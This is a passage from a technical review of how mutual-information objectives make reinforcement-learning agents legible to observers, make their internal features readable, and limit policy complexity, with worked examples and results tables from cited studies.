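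They addressed this by capping the motion's cost. In online studies, moderate exaggeration helped viewers recognise the goal, but going further brought no improvement, and extreme exaggeration made viewers less confident and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for this reaction by adding the hypothesis "I do not know what this agent is doing".

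### The cost of legibility in return

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, apply an observer model to policies that have already been through training. Each policy comes with Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. They adjust these values for the current goal:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + λ log P(g∣s,a)

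P(g∣s,a) is the probability the modelled observer assigns to the true policy after seeing the action. If the observer knows the agent's policies and initially considers them equally likely, the average of the added term log P(g∣s,a) over the agent's own actions equals the divergence used by Strouse and colleagues, minus a constant. The two methods therefore reward the same thing in the current state. But Persiani and Hellström's Q-values include only future task reward, so their agent favours revealing actions now but does not plan to reach states where it could reveal more.

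They tested this in simulated tunnels containing obstacles and patches of four colours. Each agent earned reward for walking on its own colour, and the observer had to work out the colour from the agent's actions. Below, "reward collected" means the share of the maximum reward available for that colour.

| λ | Reward collected, own colour | Reward collected, other colours | Tunnels completed | Observer's belief in the true policy |
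|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent became more legible mainly by avoiding the other colours. Without the term, the observer's belief was barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. Raising λ to 0.5 gave two-thirds of the improvement, but the agent hit obstacles much more often at the highest values. In some layouts, a high λ kept the agent off its own colour even when no obstacle was in the way.

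Persiani and Hellström (2022) repeat these results in *The Mirror Agent Model* and describe legibility as a trade-off with optimal behaviour. Between the lowest and highest λ, the observer's belief rose by a factor of 1.7 and the reward collected fell by about 6%. Failed tunnels rose from 1% to 13%, so the fall in reward alone understates the trade-off. The belief is an average over single steps, each judged without reference to earlier ones, so an observer who remembered those steps could do better. Legibility was measured with the same model the agent had optimised against, so the last column shows that the optimisation worked, but not how well any other observer would read the behaviour.

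### Legible leaders in teams

A policy-legible decision process rewards the agent only for legibility. In each state, the agent earns P(g∣s,a), the probability that its action points to the true goal rather than another, and it plans to maximise the total over time. Unlike Persiani and Hellström's agent, it can therefore move to states where its later actions will reveal the goal more clearly. The task affects the reward only indirectly, through the Q-values that determine which actions suit which goal. Liu and colleagues warn that such an agent is not guaranteed to reach its goal. This is probably because the agent earns some reward at every step, even when it gets no closer to the goal.

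*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested whether a leader trained this way helps a team. The leader knew the order in which the team had to complete its targets, and the follower inferred the next target from the leader's behaviour. The comparison team had a leader trained only on the task.

In one task, two agents had to meet at each of six food items to pick it up. Across 250 simulations per grid size, teams with a legible leader were significantly faster on five of seven grids. On the other two, the difference was about one step. Followers identified the next item up to one step sooner on the small grids and 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest, where the leader had more room to choose a distinctive path.

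The other task was to catch seven fleeing prey. On a 10 × 10 grid, the team with the legible leader needed about 90 steps, while the team with the ordinary leader needed about 113. On a 15 × 15 grid, the legible leader's follower still identified the next prey sooner, but both teams took about 135 steps. On a 20 × 20 grid, neither measure differed significantly. Faria and colleagues suggest that the ordinary leader's direct pursuit gave the prey less chance to cluster. A legible leader can thus lose as much time on its own route as it saves its partner, and they propose switching between legible and direct behaviour as the situation changes.

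### Observers who see only part of the route

An agent that knows what its observer can see may need to take a detour to be seen. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies a maze with three possible goals in which the observer sees the agent only when it crosses one row. The planner tracks the observer's belief. Each step adds a small penalty for moving and another that grows with the distance between that belief and the truth.

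The resulting routes were longer. When discounted costs are converted into moves, the agent took 16 moves to the left goal instead of 14, and 20 to the middle goal instead of 12. On the way to the left goal, it entered the leftmost visible cell, stepped out of sight and came back several times before going on. Each appearance strengthened the observer's belief, which reduced the penalty for the long hidden walk that followed. The agent didn't do this when the remaining walk was short. In another maze, where the observer noticed the agent in a visible cell only half the time, the agent chose a longer route with more visible cells.

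A person might find the pacing odd. When Lepers and colleagues asked for explicable behaviour in the same maze, the agent went directly through a visible cell that suited all three goals and gave no hint of which one it was pursuing. They also had to keep a movement penalty in the legibility objective, because once the observer is nearly certain of the goal, the penalty for a wrong belief almost vanishes and the agent has little other reason to reach it.

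Liu and colleagues reduce the incentive to loop by rewarding only changes in the observer's belief. If they measure the belief in bits, a move that raises the probability of the true goal from 50% to 82% earns 0.71 bits, and a move that undoes this loses the same amount. Without discounting, a loop that returns the observer to its earlier belief earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this two-move loop still earns 0.007 bits, because the loss comes one step after the gain and is discounted more.

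This reward weakens the agent's incentive to reveal its goal early. If the observer always becomes certain by the end, the undiscounted total is the same no matter when that happens. In that case, only discounting or a team reward that depends on the follower's speed favours an early signal.

### Choosing between the two approaches

With the information term, the designer doesn't have to specify how an observer thinks or estimate which paths people consider efficient. That estimate is hard to obtain for a robot arm with many joints, and Dragan and Srinivasa say that even they don't know what people expect of such an arm. But the term gives only an upper limit on what an observer can infer. An observer might reverse the two habits in the earlier example and think "up" has probability 0.2 under A and 0.9 under B. After one "up", that observer would give A a probability of 18% instead of 82%,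 though the information is 0.40 bits in either case.

An explicit model can represent such mistaken expectations, and Lepers and colleagues show that it can also represent a restricted view. It is therefore the better choice for a robot that strangers will meet once, provided the designer limits how far the optimiser can go beyond behaviour the model describes well. The information term suits partners who can practise together. In the grid game, the second agent trained for 200,000 steps beside a partner whose policy no longer changed, which is ample time to learn its habits.

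## Making internal features readable

An engineer investigating a failure usually needs to know more than the agent's goal. If a game-playing agent lets a ball past, it may not have detected the ball, or it may have detected it and moved the wrong way. These faults need different repairs but look the same from outside. To tell them apart, the engineer has to examine the encoder, the part of the network that turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, which the policy uses to choose actions.

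Training on task reward alone does not encourage the encoder to represent the ball's position in a form that people can read. An information term can encourage this by rewarding features that are informative about the state of the environment. But camera images aren't labelled with that state, so the designer needs a substitute for it during training.

### Learning from successive frames

In ST-DIM (Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax), a method from Anand and colleagues, an encoder compresses each frame of an Atari game into 256 features. It learns through a contrastive task in which it sees one frame and has to pick out the true next frame from 64 candidates. Positions and scores help with this because they barely change from one frame to the next, while random flicker doesn't help.

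An encoder trained to pick the matching frame from a set of whole frames can score well by relying on a single detail, such as the on-screen clock in the game Boxing. If a round lasts 120 seconds and the set contains 64 frames from random moments, reading only the clock already earns the encoder about 3.8 of the possible 4.16 nats, so it gains little by also learning where the boxers are.

ST-DIM therefore holds a separate line-up for each patch of the next frame. A patch covers about a sixteenth of the image, and the score for a candidate is

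g = φ(xₜ)ᵀ W φₘₙ(xₜ₊₁)

Here φ(xₜ) is the feature list for the whole current frame, φₘₙ(xₜ₊₁) describes the patch in row m and column n of the next frame, and W is a matrix adjusted during training. The clock does little to identify a patch that doesn't show it, so the encoder has to learn what else is on the screen. A second set of line-ups matches each patch with the same patch one frame later, and the total loss is the sum over all the line-ups in both sets. Because the score is a simple product, training also encourages features that predict one another linearly, which suits them to a linear probe.

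### What the probes could read

To test the features, Anand and colleagues needed to know the true state of each game. An Atari console stores this state in 128 bytes of memory, and they used commented copies of the games' code to learn what many of those bytes meant. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games, such as the ball's coordinates in Pong and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge.

They then froze the encoder and trained one linear probe per variable on 35,000 frames to predict which of the 256 possible byte values the variable held. The table gives the probes' F1 scores on new frames. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a probe's answers are right with how many cases of each value it finds. CPC is the contrastive method of van den Oord and colleagues, which compares whole frames.

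| Variables | Untrained encoder | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of small objects | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

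Averaged over games, ST-DIM scored 0.68, higher than every other method that used no labels. An untrained encoder with random weights averaged 0.44, more than a network trained to compress and reconstruct the frames (0.40), so a probe score of 0.4 is no evidence that training achieved anything. When the wrong candidates came from a different game and the method made no comparison over time, the average fell to 0.26, below that of the untrained encoder, presumably because telling two games apart takes little knowledge of what is happening in either.

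ST-DIM fell furthest short of the label-trained encoder on the position of the player's character. In Boxing it scored 0.92 for the clock and 0.88 for the player's score, but only 0.51 to 0.56 for the boxers' horizontal positions and 0.37 to 0.38 for their vertical ones. CPC did much worse, with 0.79 for the clock and 0.04 for both vertical positions. Pixel prediction scored only 0.27 for the clock but slightly beat ST-DIM on vertical positions, since boxers fill many more pixels than clock digits do. These scores count an answer that is one pixel off as wrong, so they may understate how useful the features are to an engineer who only needs a rough position.

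The approach can also work when the agent can't observe everything. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) adapts ST-DIM to that case and reports a mean probe accuracy of about 66%, compared with about 38% for supervised training.

### Whether the features are enough to act on

A probe score averages over many cases, but an agent can fail because its features lack a single fact. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) examine which mutual-information objectives guarantee features that can support the best policy. They call features sufficient if any two states with the same features also have the same optimal Q-values, meaning the best return the agent can get after each action. Sharing a best action isn't enough, because the agent might then be able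 to represent the best policy but fail to learn it. The condition has to hold for every reward that depends on the state, since the encoder may learn before anyone has chosen a task.

They compare three terms, with Z for the features and A for the action:

| Term | Formula | Always sufficient? | What the features may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) | Yes | Only what is unpredictable |
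| State-only | I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ) | No | Differences that matter only in combination with an action |
| Inverse | I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ∣Zₜ) | No | Things the agent can't influence, such as a traffic light |

ST-DIM's objective is of the state-only kind. Rakelly and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example that has four states and two actions. Here they are four rooms, and a robot that can turn left or right:

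1. From the hall, a left turn leads to the west room and a right turn to the east room. The same is true from the kitchen.
2. From the west room, a right turn leads to the kitchen and a left turn to the hall.
3. From the east room, a left turn leads to the kitchen and a right turn to the hall.

Only the kitchen gives a reward. The training data come from a robot that turns at random, so it spends a quarter of its time in each room.

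If the encoder gives every room its own features, the next room has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the current room leaves 1 bit, so the state-only information is 1 bit. If the encoder instead gives the west and east rooms the same features, the entropy of the next features drops to 1.5 bits. The next features are then certain from the hall or the kitchen, but have two equally likely values from a side room, so an average of 0.5 bits remains. The information is again 1 bit, which is the maximum, because features can't share more information than the rooms themselves do. Both encoders therefore score equally on the objective. But with the merged features, a robot in a side room can't tell which way the kitchen is. In Rakelly and colleagues' calculation, the best policy they could compute from such merged features earned half the optimal return.

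Including the action removes the tie. The forward information is 2 bits with four distinct rooms, because the current room and the turn determine the next room, but only 1 bit with the side rooms merged.

The same failures appeared in a simple video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 random moves, froze them and then trained policies on their features. Features from the inverse term preserved the fruit's position poorly because the agent doesn't control the fruit, and the policy trained on them learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. In a second version, the paddle also had to open a gripper. A decoder could predict the gripper's state from state-only features no better than chance, so an agent using them could do no better than open it at random. Forward features worked in both versions.

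The forward guarantee has limits. The features must keep all predictable information, including scenery that has nothing to do with the task, so an encoder of limited size might use its capacity on a moving background. The proof also requires the reward to depend only on the state. Suppose instead that a lamp takes a random colour at every step and the agent earns a reward for pressing the matching button. The colour doesn't help to predict the next state, so the encoder may drop it.

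In a further experiment, Rakelly and colleagues trained networks to predict optimal Q-values directly. The average errors were about the same for sufficient and insufficient features, but the resulting policies differed in quality. The researchers suggest that small errors in a few states can change behaviour a great deal. Similarly, an average probe score could hide errors in the few states where they affect behaviour most.

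In robotics, *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) offers some support for forward prediction. On a task with two Baoding balls, the features of an agent that also learned forward dynamics had nearly three times as much estimated information about the balls as those of a plain PPO agent. On a bouncing task, only the forward-dynamics agent had features that captured both the ball's vertical velocity and its position.

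Two recent papers on teams of agents train features with interpretability in mind. *Escaping Local Views* trains concepts to preserve information about the global state. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) preserves information about the team's best joint action and penalises other information. The second approach discards irrelevant details, but an engineer may then be unable to read facts that the best action does not depend on.

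### Keeping quantities apart

A set of features can encode a quantity even when no single feature represents it. Suppose an agent's position is (x, y) and its two features are 2x + y and x − y. A linear probe can recover both coordinates exactly; x, for example, is a third of the features' sum. But someone who watches either feature alone can't tell whether the agent moved sideways or upwards. These features have the same mutual information with the state as x and y do, so a training term that rewards only information about the state scores both pairs equally.

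A disentangled representation gives each quantity its own feature. The usual way to learn one is to penalise mutual information between features, which works if the quantities are independent in the world. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where they are correlated. In its experiments, the agent controls one of two objects with slightly different shapes. Object A is blue in 95% of episodes and object B is green in 95%. Shape and colour then share 0.71 bits of mutual information, so an encoder with one perfect feature for each would incur a penalty of 0.71 bits. It can avoid the penalty by merging the two into one feature, but the agent then performs badly on unusual combinations of shape and colour.

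Their method, CMID, penalises only the information that the recent past doesn't explain. For each feature n it minimises

I(zₜⁿ; zₜ⁻ⁿ ∣ zₜ₋₁ⁿ, aₜ₋₁)

where zₜ⁻ⁿ stands for all the other features at time t. Colour doesn't change during an episode, so the previous value of a colour feature already gives its present value, and a shape feature can add nothing. The correct pair now pays no penalty. Two features that both follow a swinging pole do pay one, because each reveals movement that the other's previous value and the action leave uncertain.

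The condition needs both the feature's history and the actions. The agent chooses its action by looking at several features, so knowing the action alone can create a link between otherwise unrelated features. In theory, the condition should include the whole history of both. In practice, Dunion and colleagues use one step, and longer histories slowed learning.

A second network, the discriminator, estimates the penalty. For each time step, the method finds the five other time steps in the batch with the most similar previous feature value and action, and exchanges the remaining features among them. The discriminator learns to tell real feature lists from shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make the two look alike. The encoder receives single frames because, in a stack of frames, velocity helps determine position, so even correct features would be linked.

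A zero penalty doesn't prove that the features are separate, because one feature could carry all the information while the other 55 stay constant. The encoder keeps useful detail partly because the task reward also trains it.

Dunion and colleagues added CMID to SVEA, an algorithm that learns partly from altered copies of each image. After training, they reversed the colours, so that object A was usually green. The table shows returns before any further learning. TED is an earlier disentanglement method that assumes the quantities are independent.

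| Task | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walk | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 |

Across these tests and others in which colour and shape became independent, CMID raised SVEA's return by 77% on average. It also improved returns during training, where the rare combinations had held the other agents back. On the cart task, a version of CMID without the condition did worse in training and after the reversal. CURL, which maximises the information shared by altered copies of the same image, came last of the five methods on three of the four tasks. CMID increased running time by 67%, and giving it too much weight made the best policy harder to learn.

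There is much less evidence that people could read these features. Standard measures of disentanglement assume that the quantities being separated are independent, so Dunion and colleagues mapped the pixels that affected each feature. Some of CMID's features responded mainly to the length of the pole, while one of SVEA's features responded to many parts of the image at once.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, propose a measure of how interpretable a trained policy's neurons are. For each neuron, they fit a decision tree that predicts its response from the state, and treat every path through the tree as a rule, such as "moving forwards at high speed". They then compare the two neurons that carry the most information about each rule. A large gap between them means that one neuron represents the rule. They also subtract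 the overlap between related rules, so that a neuron for "fast" doesn't score lower merely because "fast" and "slow" are correlated.

### When diverse skills recover the state

ST-DIM's probes show what training happened to preserve in 22 games. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions a skill-learning agent must recover the true state. They study Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), a relative of METRA with no task reward. Each skill z is a direction, and the guesser gives a skill a probability proportional to

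exp(⟨φ(o′) − φ(o), z⟩)

where o and o′ are successive observations. The policy earns the same reward as in METRA, ⟨φ(o′) − φ(o), z⟩. The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The skills are varied enough to span every dimension of the state.
2. Every step changes the state by the same total amount. Under a given skill, the changes cluster around that skill's direction in a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere.
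3. Over all skills together, every direction of change is equally common.
4. An ideal guesser can name the skill from a single change of state.
5. There are as many features as state variables, and training reaches the best possible value of the guesser's loss.
6. No two states produce the same observation.

If all of this holds, then φ(o) = As, where s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix. The features therefore match the state up to a linear transformation. A linear probe can read the state from them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a separate feature for each quantity. The features may be mixtures like 2x + y and x − y.

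The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy because a robot's joints have limits and gravity makes some changes far more common than others. Reizinger and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which changes in CSF's learned features had roughly the required distributions, but the theorem requires this of changes in the true state.

The researchers fitted a linear map from the features to the simulator's true state and measured how much of the variation it explained (R²). The fit was strong for three simulated robots whose encoders received the state itself. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such an encoder could pass its input through, and the researchers had added shortcut connections that make this easier. In a harder test using camera images of a four-legged robot, the features still fitted the state well, but changes in the features fitted changes in the state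 only moderately.

Two further tests on an ant robot are consistent with the theory. Agents with a small fixed set of skills had a worse fit and explored less of the environment. Agents with too few features also had a worse fit, but their skills still worked well on a task. Features can therefore be useful for a task and still work poorly with a linear probe.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a policy with completely random actions can't satisfy the objective, because nobody could infer its skill. They see this as a reason to avoid strong bonuses for randomness. DIAYN includes such a bonus, though its information term keeps the policy from becoming completely random.

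### Whether the policy uses what a probe finds

A probe can fail even when the policy has the information, and its success doesn't show that the policy uses it. Anand and colleagues probed the features of agents trained by PPO on reward alone and got an average F1 of 0.27, below the 0.38 of an untrained encoder on the same frames. Their Pong agent won by the maximum 21 points, but its features had an F1 of only 0.09. An agent can't play that well without responding to the ball. It may encode the ball's position nonlinearly, or keep only what it needs, such as whether the ball is above or below the paddle. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

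*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure for agents whose task involves a hidden automaton, a system that is always in one of a limited number of states. It first corrects the probe's accuracy for easy guesses:

recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If one state occurs 80% of the time and the probe is right 90% of the time, recovery is only 0.5. A control task guards against a probe that learns patterns of its own instead of reading the features. The paper also tests probes on random play, because a policy that keeps the automaton in a few familiar states makes the probe's job easier.

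The researchers then shift the features along the direction that the probe associates with a different state, and check whether the agent's preferred action changes as the automaton's rules predict. They compare this with an equally large shift in a random direction. If only the first shift produces the predicted action, the policy is sensitive to that direction. A shift can still push the features to values that never occur in normal operation, so a changed action is stronger evidence when a small shift produces it.

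An experimenter can also intervene on the world, as Dunion and colleagues did by testing agents with independent colours and with reversed ones. The tests differed only in how often unusual colours appeared. With reversed colours, plain SVEA's return was 37% lower on the cart task and 29% lower on the walking task, so its policy was relying on colour. With CMID, the differences were 15% and 3%. SVEA's return was only 7% lower on the finger task, and it was higher on the standing task, though those scores varied widely between runs.

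## Limiting how much of the state a policy uses

Plain SVEA did worse when Dunion and colleagues reversed the colours because its policy had come to depend on colour. A designer can discourage unneeded dependence during training by penalising the information between states and actions:

objective = expected return − λ × I(S;A)

Researchers call I(S;A) policy complexity. A policy that uses less of the state leaves less to explain, but most work on penalising policy complexity has other aims, such as faster learning or models of limited attention. For example, *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* reports that mice performed a perceptual task almost as well as their measured policy complexity allowed.

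### The best policy for a given penalty

Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, work out what the penalty does to the best policy. Consider a single decision in state s, and let p(a) be the frequency of action a averaged over all states. If p(a) is fixed, the agent should maximise

Σ π(a∣s) [r(s,a) − λ log (π(a∣s)/p(a))]

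Now define a candidate policy:

π\*(a∣s) = p(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(s,a) and substituting it into the sum gives

λ log Z(s) − λ D(π‖π\*)

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Under π\*, an action's probability is its average frequency multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's reward in this state. A large λ keeps this factor close to 1, so the agent stays close to its average behaviour.

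The average frequencies depend on the policy in turn, so the algorithm alternates between computing p from π and π from p. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that this converges to the best policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability. In a task with several steps, the algorithm adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward. It has converged in small grid worlds, but there is no general proof that it will, because the average makes the policy in each state depend on the policy in the others.

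Suppose there are two states, and the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The table gives the best policy when the states are equally common and when one is nine times as common as the other. The formula uses natural logarithms, so λ is the penalty per nat, but the table gives the information in bits.

| λ | Equally common: correct | Information | Nine to one: correct in the common state | Correct in the rare state | Information |
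|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.87 | 99.8% | 84% | 0.34 |

When the states are not equally likely, the agent takes the same action in every state until λ drops below 0.455, when it starts to act differently in the rare state. This threshold also depends on the reward, so if the right action in the rare state earned a reward of 5, the agent would already act differently there at λ = 1.

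With equally likely states and λ = 1, the penalty makes the policy simpler by the formula's measure but its behaviour less clear. A reader who knows the policy and sees the state can predict the action only 73% of the time, compared with 100% without the penalty. The designer could make the agent always take its most probable action after training, but the policy would then carry the full bit of information about the state, as it would without the penalty.

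Policy complexity also differs from the length of a policy's description. An agent that visits all 64 squares of a chessboard equally often, turning left on 32 of them and right on the others, has a policy complexity of 1 bit whichever squares those are. If the 32 squares are the left half of the board, one sentence describes the policy. If they are scattered at random, specifying them takes about 61 bits, nearly one per square. The penalty is the same for both policies, so it does not favour the one that is easier to describe.

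### States where the goal matters

In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) penalise only the information that actions carry about the goal given the state, I(A;G∣S). They want agents to learn habits that work for many goals and to depart from them only where the goal makes enough difference. They call the states where agents depart from these habits decision states. Strouse and colleagues use the same penalty to make agents hide their goals.

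In one example, an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, and the goal is at either end of the crossbar. The agent walks up the stem whatever its goal, so its actions there carry no information about the goal. At the junction they carry 1 bit. After the turn it can keep going straight. A reader who knows that the junction is the only decision state can sum up the policy as "walk forward, and turn towards the goal at the junction". Some older methods for finding important states select those that lie on many successful routes, which would pick out every cell of this maze.

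The network has two parts. An encoder turns the state and goal into a noisy list of numbers z, and a second network chooses the action from z and the state. This design borrows from the information bottleneck, a method from 1999 that compresses an input X into a representation Z while preserving what Z reveals about a target Y:

I(Z;Y) − λ × I(Z;X)

InfoBot has reward in place of the first term. Since the action can't carry more information about the goal than z does, it is enough to penalise z. In practice, Goyal and colleagues use an upper bound, the divergence of z's distribution from a fixed bell curve q(z). Averaged over the goals in one state, that bound equals

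I(Z;G∣S=s) + D(p(z∣s)‖q(z))

The second part can be positive even where the goal has no effect, if z varies with the state alone. Training also reduces this part, but not necessarily to zero. A map of the penalty can therefore mark a state as a decision state even though the agent makes no decision there.

Goyal and colleagues trained agents in small mazes and tested them in larger ones. In one task, the agent started in the central room of a three-by-three block and had to find an object in one of the others. The table gives success rates after training in the smallest rooms.

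| Agent | Medium rooms | Large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot's network without the penalty | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows that the improvement came from the penalty, since the network alone did worse than a standard agent. The penalised agents' strategies were also easy to describe. In this task, the agent went straight from doorway to doorway, and in a chain of rooms where it could see only a few squares, it followed the walls. Goyal and colleagues don't report whether the unpenalised agents' strategies were harder to describe.

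This method requires someone to supply the goals. *Unsupervised Discovery of Decision States through Intrinsic Control* (Modhe, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) replaces them with latent codes. The agent is rewarded when its code can be inferred from its final position, and penalised for information about the code at each step. In an empty 5 × 5 grid with two codes, the agent learned to finish in one half or the other, and the decision states lay along the line between the halves. In a room at the end of a corridor, they appeared near the corridor's mouth and along a line across the room.

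Modhe and colleagues expect decision states to make an agent's behaviour more interpretable, and they describe the decision states they found as interpretable. Their evidence is two heat maps that look sensible to them. When the agent started each episode in a random cell, the map became smooth and hard to interpret. A follow-up paper, *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019), did find distinct decision states with random starts, in a four-room world and a maze, using λ = 0.001. At λ = 1, some agents learned no usable codes and their maps were blank.

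Both groups also tested whether decision states are useful, by giving new agents a bonus for visiting them in unfamiliar mazes. Goyal and colleagues report 85% success with five rooms, compared with 54% for the best rival and 0% for a bonus based only on how rarely the agent had visited a state. Modhe and colleagues trained for about ten times as many steps and got a different ranking:

| Source of the bonus | Five small rooms | Six large rooms |
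|---|---|---|
| Decision states from codes | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| InfoBot, reimplemented | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| Visit counts only | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| Encoder with random weights | 98.8% | 79.5% |

In the small rooms, a meaningless map worked as well as a learned one, so success there is no evidence that the map was right. The large rooms give better evidence. A bonus for corners and doorways, which a person might well mark as important, reached only 85.9% in them, so the states that help an agent explore may not be the ones a person would choose.

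### Simpler policies in changing worlds

MI-SARSA, the algorithm in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, penalises dependence on the whole state. It keeps a running average p(a) of how often the agent takes each action, and replaces the reward at each step with

r − λ [log π(a∣s) − log p(a)]

An action that is common in the current state but rare in others is therefore penalised most. The researchers tested the algorithm in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path beside a cliff. They varied λ from 0 to 5 and trained 50 agents at each setting. In both worlds, return rose with policy complexity.

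The remaining complexity was concentrated near the holes, near the goal and on the narrow path above the cliff, where mistakes greatly reduce the reward. The paper uses this pattern to predict where a person or animal would take longer to decide. Someone inspecting the policy could also use it to choose which states to look at first.

A second experiment put each agent through 20 versions of a world, with 100 episodes in each. The holes moved between versions of the lake, and new hazards appeared in different places on the cliff. Agents with little or no penalty lost a lot of return after each change, and a heavier penalty made the drop smaller. But the return agents reached by the end of each version fell steadily as λ rose. At the highest values of λ, return went up after a change, because the agents were still learning the previous version when it ended. A small drop is therefore weak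 evidence that an agent has learned general habits, since it can also mean that the agent had learned little before the change.

Penalising only policy complexity, I(S;A), doesn't control where in the network the simplification happens. *Disentangling representation and policy complexity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a master's thesis from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, places a discrete code X between the state and the action, with separate penalties on I(S;X), the information the code contains about the state, and I(X;A), the information that passes from the code to the action. Policy complexity can't exceed either quantity, but it can be low while the code still holds many details that don't affect the action. An engineer reading the code would have to sort through those details.

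The thesis tests 81 combinations of the two weights in each of two grid worlds. Performance fell mainly when either weight reached 1. A strong penalty on the policy could increase the information in the code, so a designer who wants a simple code has to penalise the code itself. A strong penalty on the code could reduce the information in the actions by removing details that the policy needed. In earlier runs with a single penalty on I(S;A), weights up to 1 preserved high reward but did little to reduce the estimated information, so they would have made the policy little easier to interpret.

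### Grouping states and actions

Even a simple policy can leave a reader with a long list of states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) shortens the list by grouping states and actions that have similar consequences. An action's group can depend on the state. For example, a walker advances its free leg by moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. Grouping by function combines these two commands into one action, "advance the free leg".

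The method comes from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses some detail. In this report's notation, it minimises

distortion + λ × [I(S̄;S) + I(Ā;S,A∣S̄)]

where S̄ is the group of states and Ā the group of actions. The distortion measures how far the rewards and next states of a state-action pair differ from those of the pair that represents its group. Training starts with coarse groups. Once the agent's learning error within those groups is about as small as the error caused by the grouping, the method lowers λ and makes the groups finer.

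Rosas tested this on three small tasks: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi that picks up and drops off a passenger, and fetching a key to open a door. The table shows how much detail was left when the policy first reached optimal performance, as a share of the original number of states, actions or pairs. For comparison, it includes a method that merges only exactly equivalent pairs.

| Task | Pairs left by exact merging | Pairs left by Rosas's method | States left | Actions left |
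|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| Key and door | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The figures are effective numbers, calculated as 2 to the power of the information in bits. They show that in the four-rooms task, the agent can ignore many differences between positions but needs most of its moves. In the taxi task, most of the reduction comes from the actions, because picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places.

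Rosas also tried to describe what the state groups represented. In a task that involves keeping a ring of computers running, he measured how much information the groups shared with quantities a person could describe. They shared 1.20 bits with the pattern of failures among sets of three neighbours and 0.97 bits with the total number of failures. After normalisation, none of the reported quantities scored above 0.47, so no single one matched the groups closely.

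The groups can also be soft, with one state belonging partly to several. For interpretation, Rosas suggests hard groups, where the designer controls the detail by choosing the number of groups. A reader could then list the members of each group. All these experiments used worlds small enough for the algorithm to list every state, which is impossible with camera images.

### Keeping an explanatory tree small

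In the chessboard example, information was a poor guide to the length of an explanation. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes that length in the objective. Its method, RAMi, fits a decision tree that imitates the network's estimates of how much better or worse each action is than usual. The trained policy is unchanged, so the agent loses no return, but the tree may describe the policy incorrectly.

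They start from the information bottleneck, with the tree as the compressed representation. It should say a lot about the network's estimates and little about the input. They turn this into a cost in bits:

cost = bits to describe the errors + λ × bits to describe the tree

Each extra split must reduce the errors enough to justify the longer description it requires. A search algorithm compares whole sequences of splits, whereas standard methods choose the best split one at a time.

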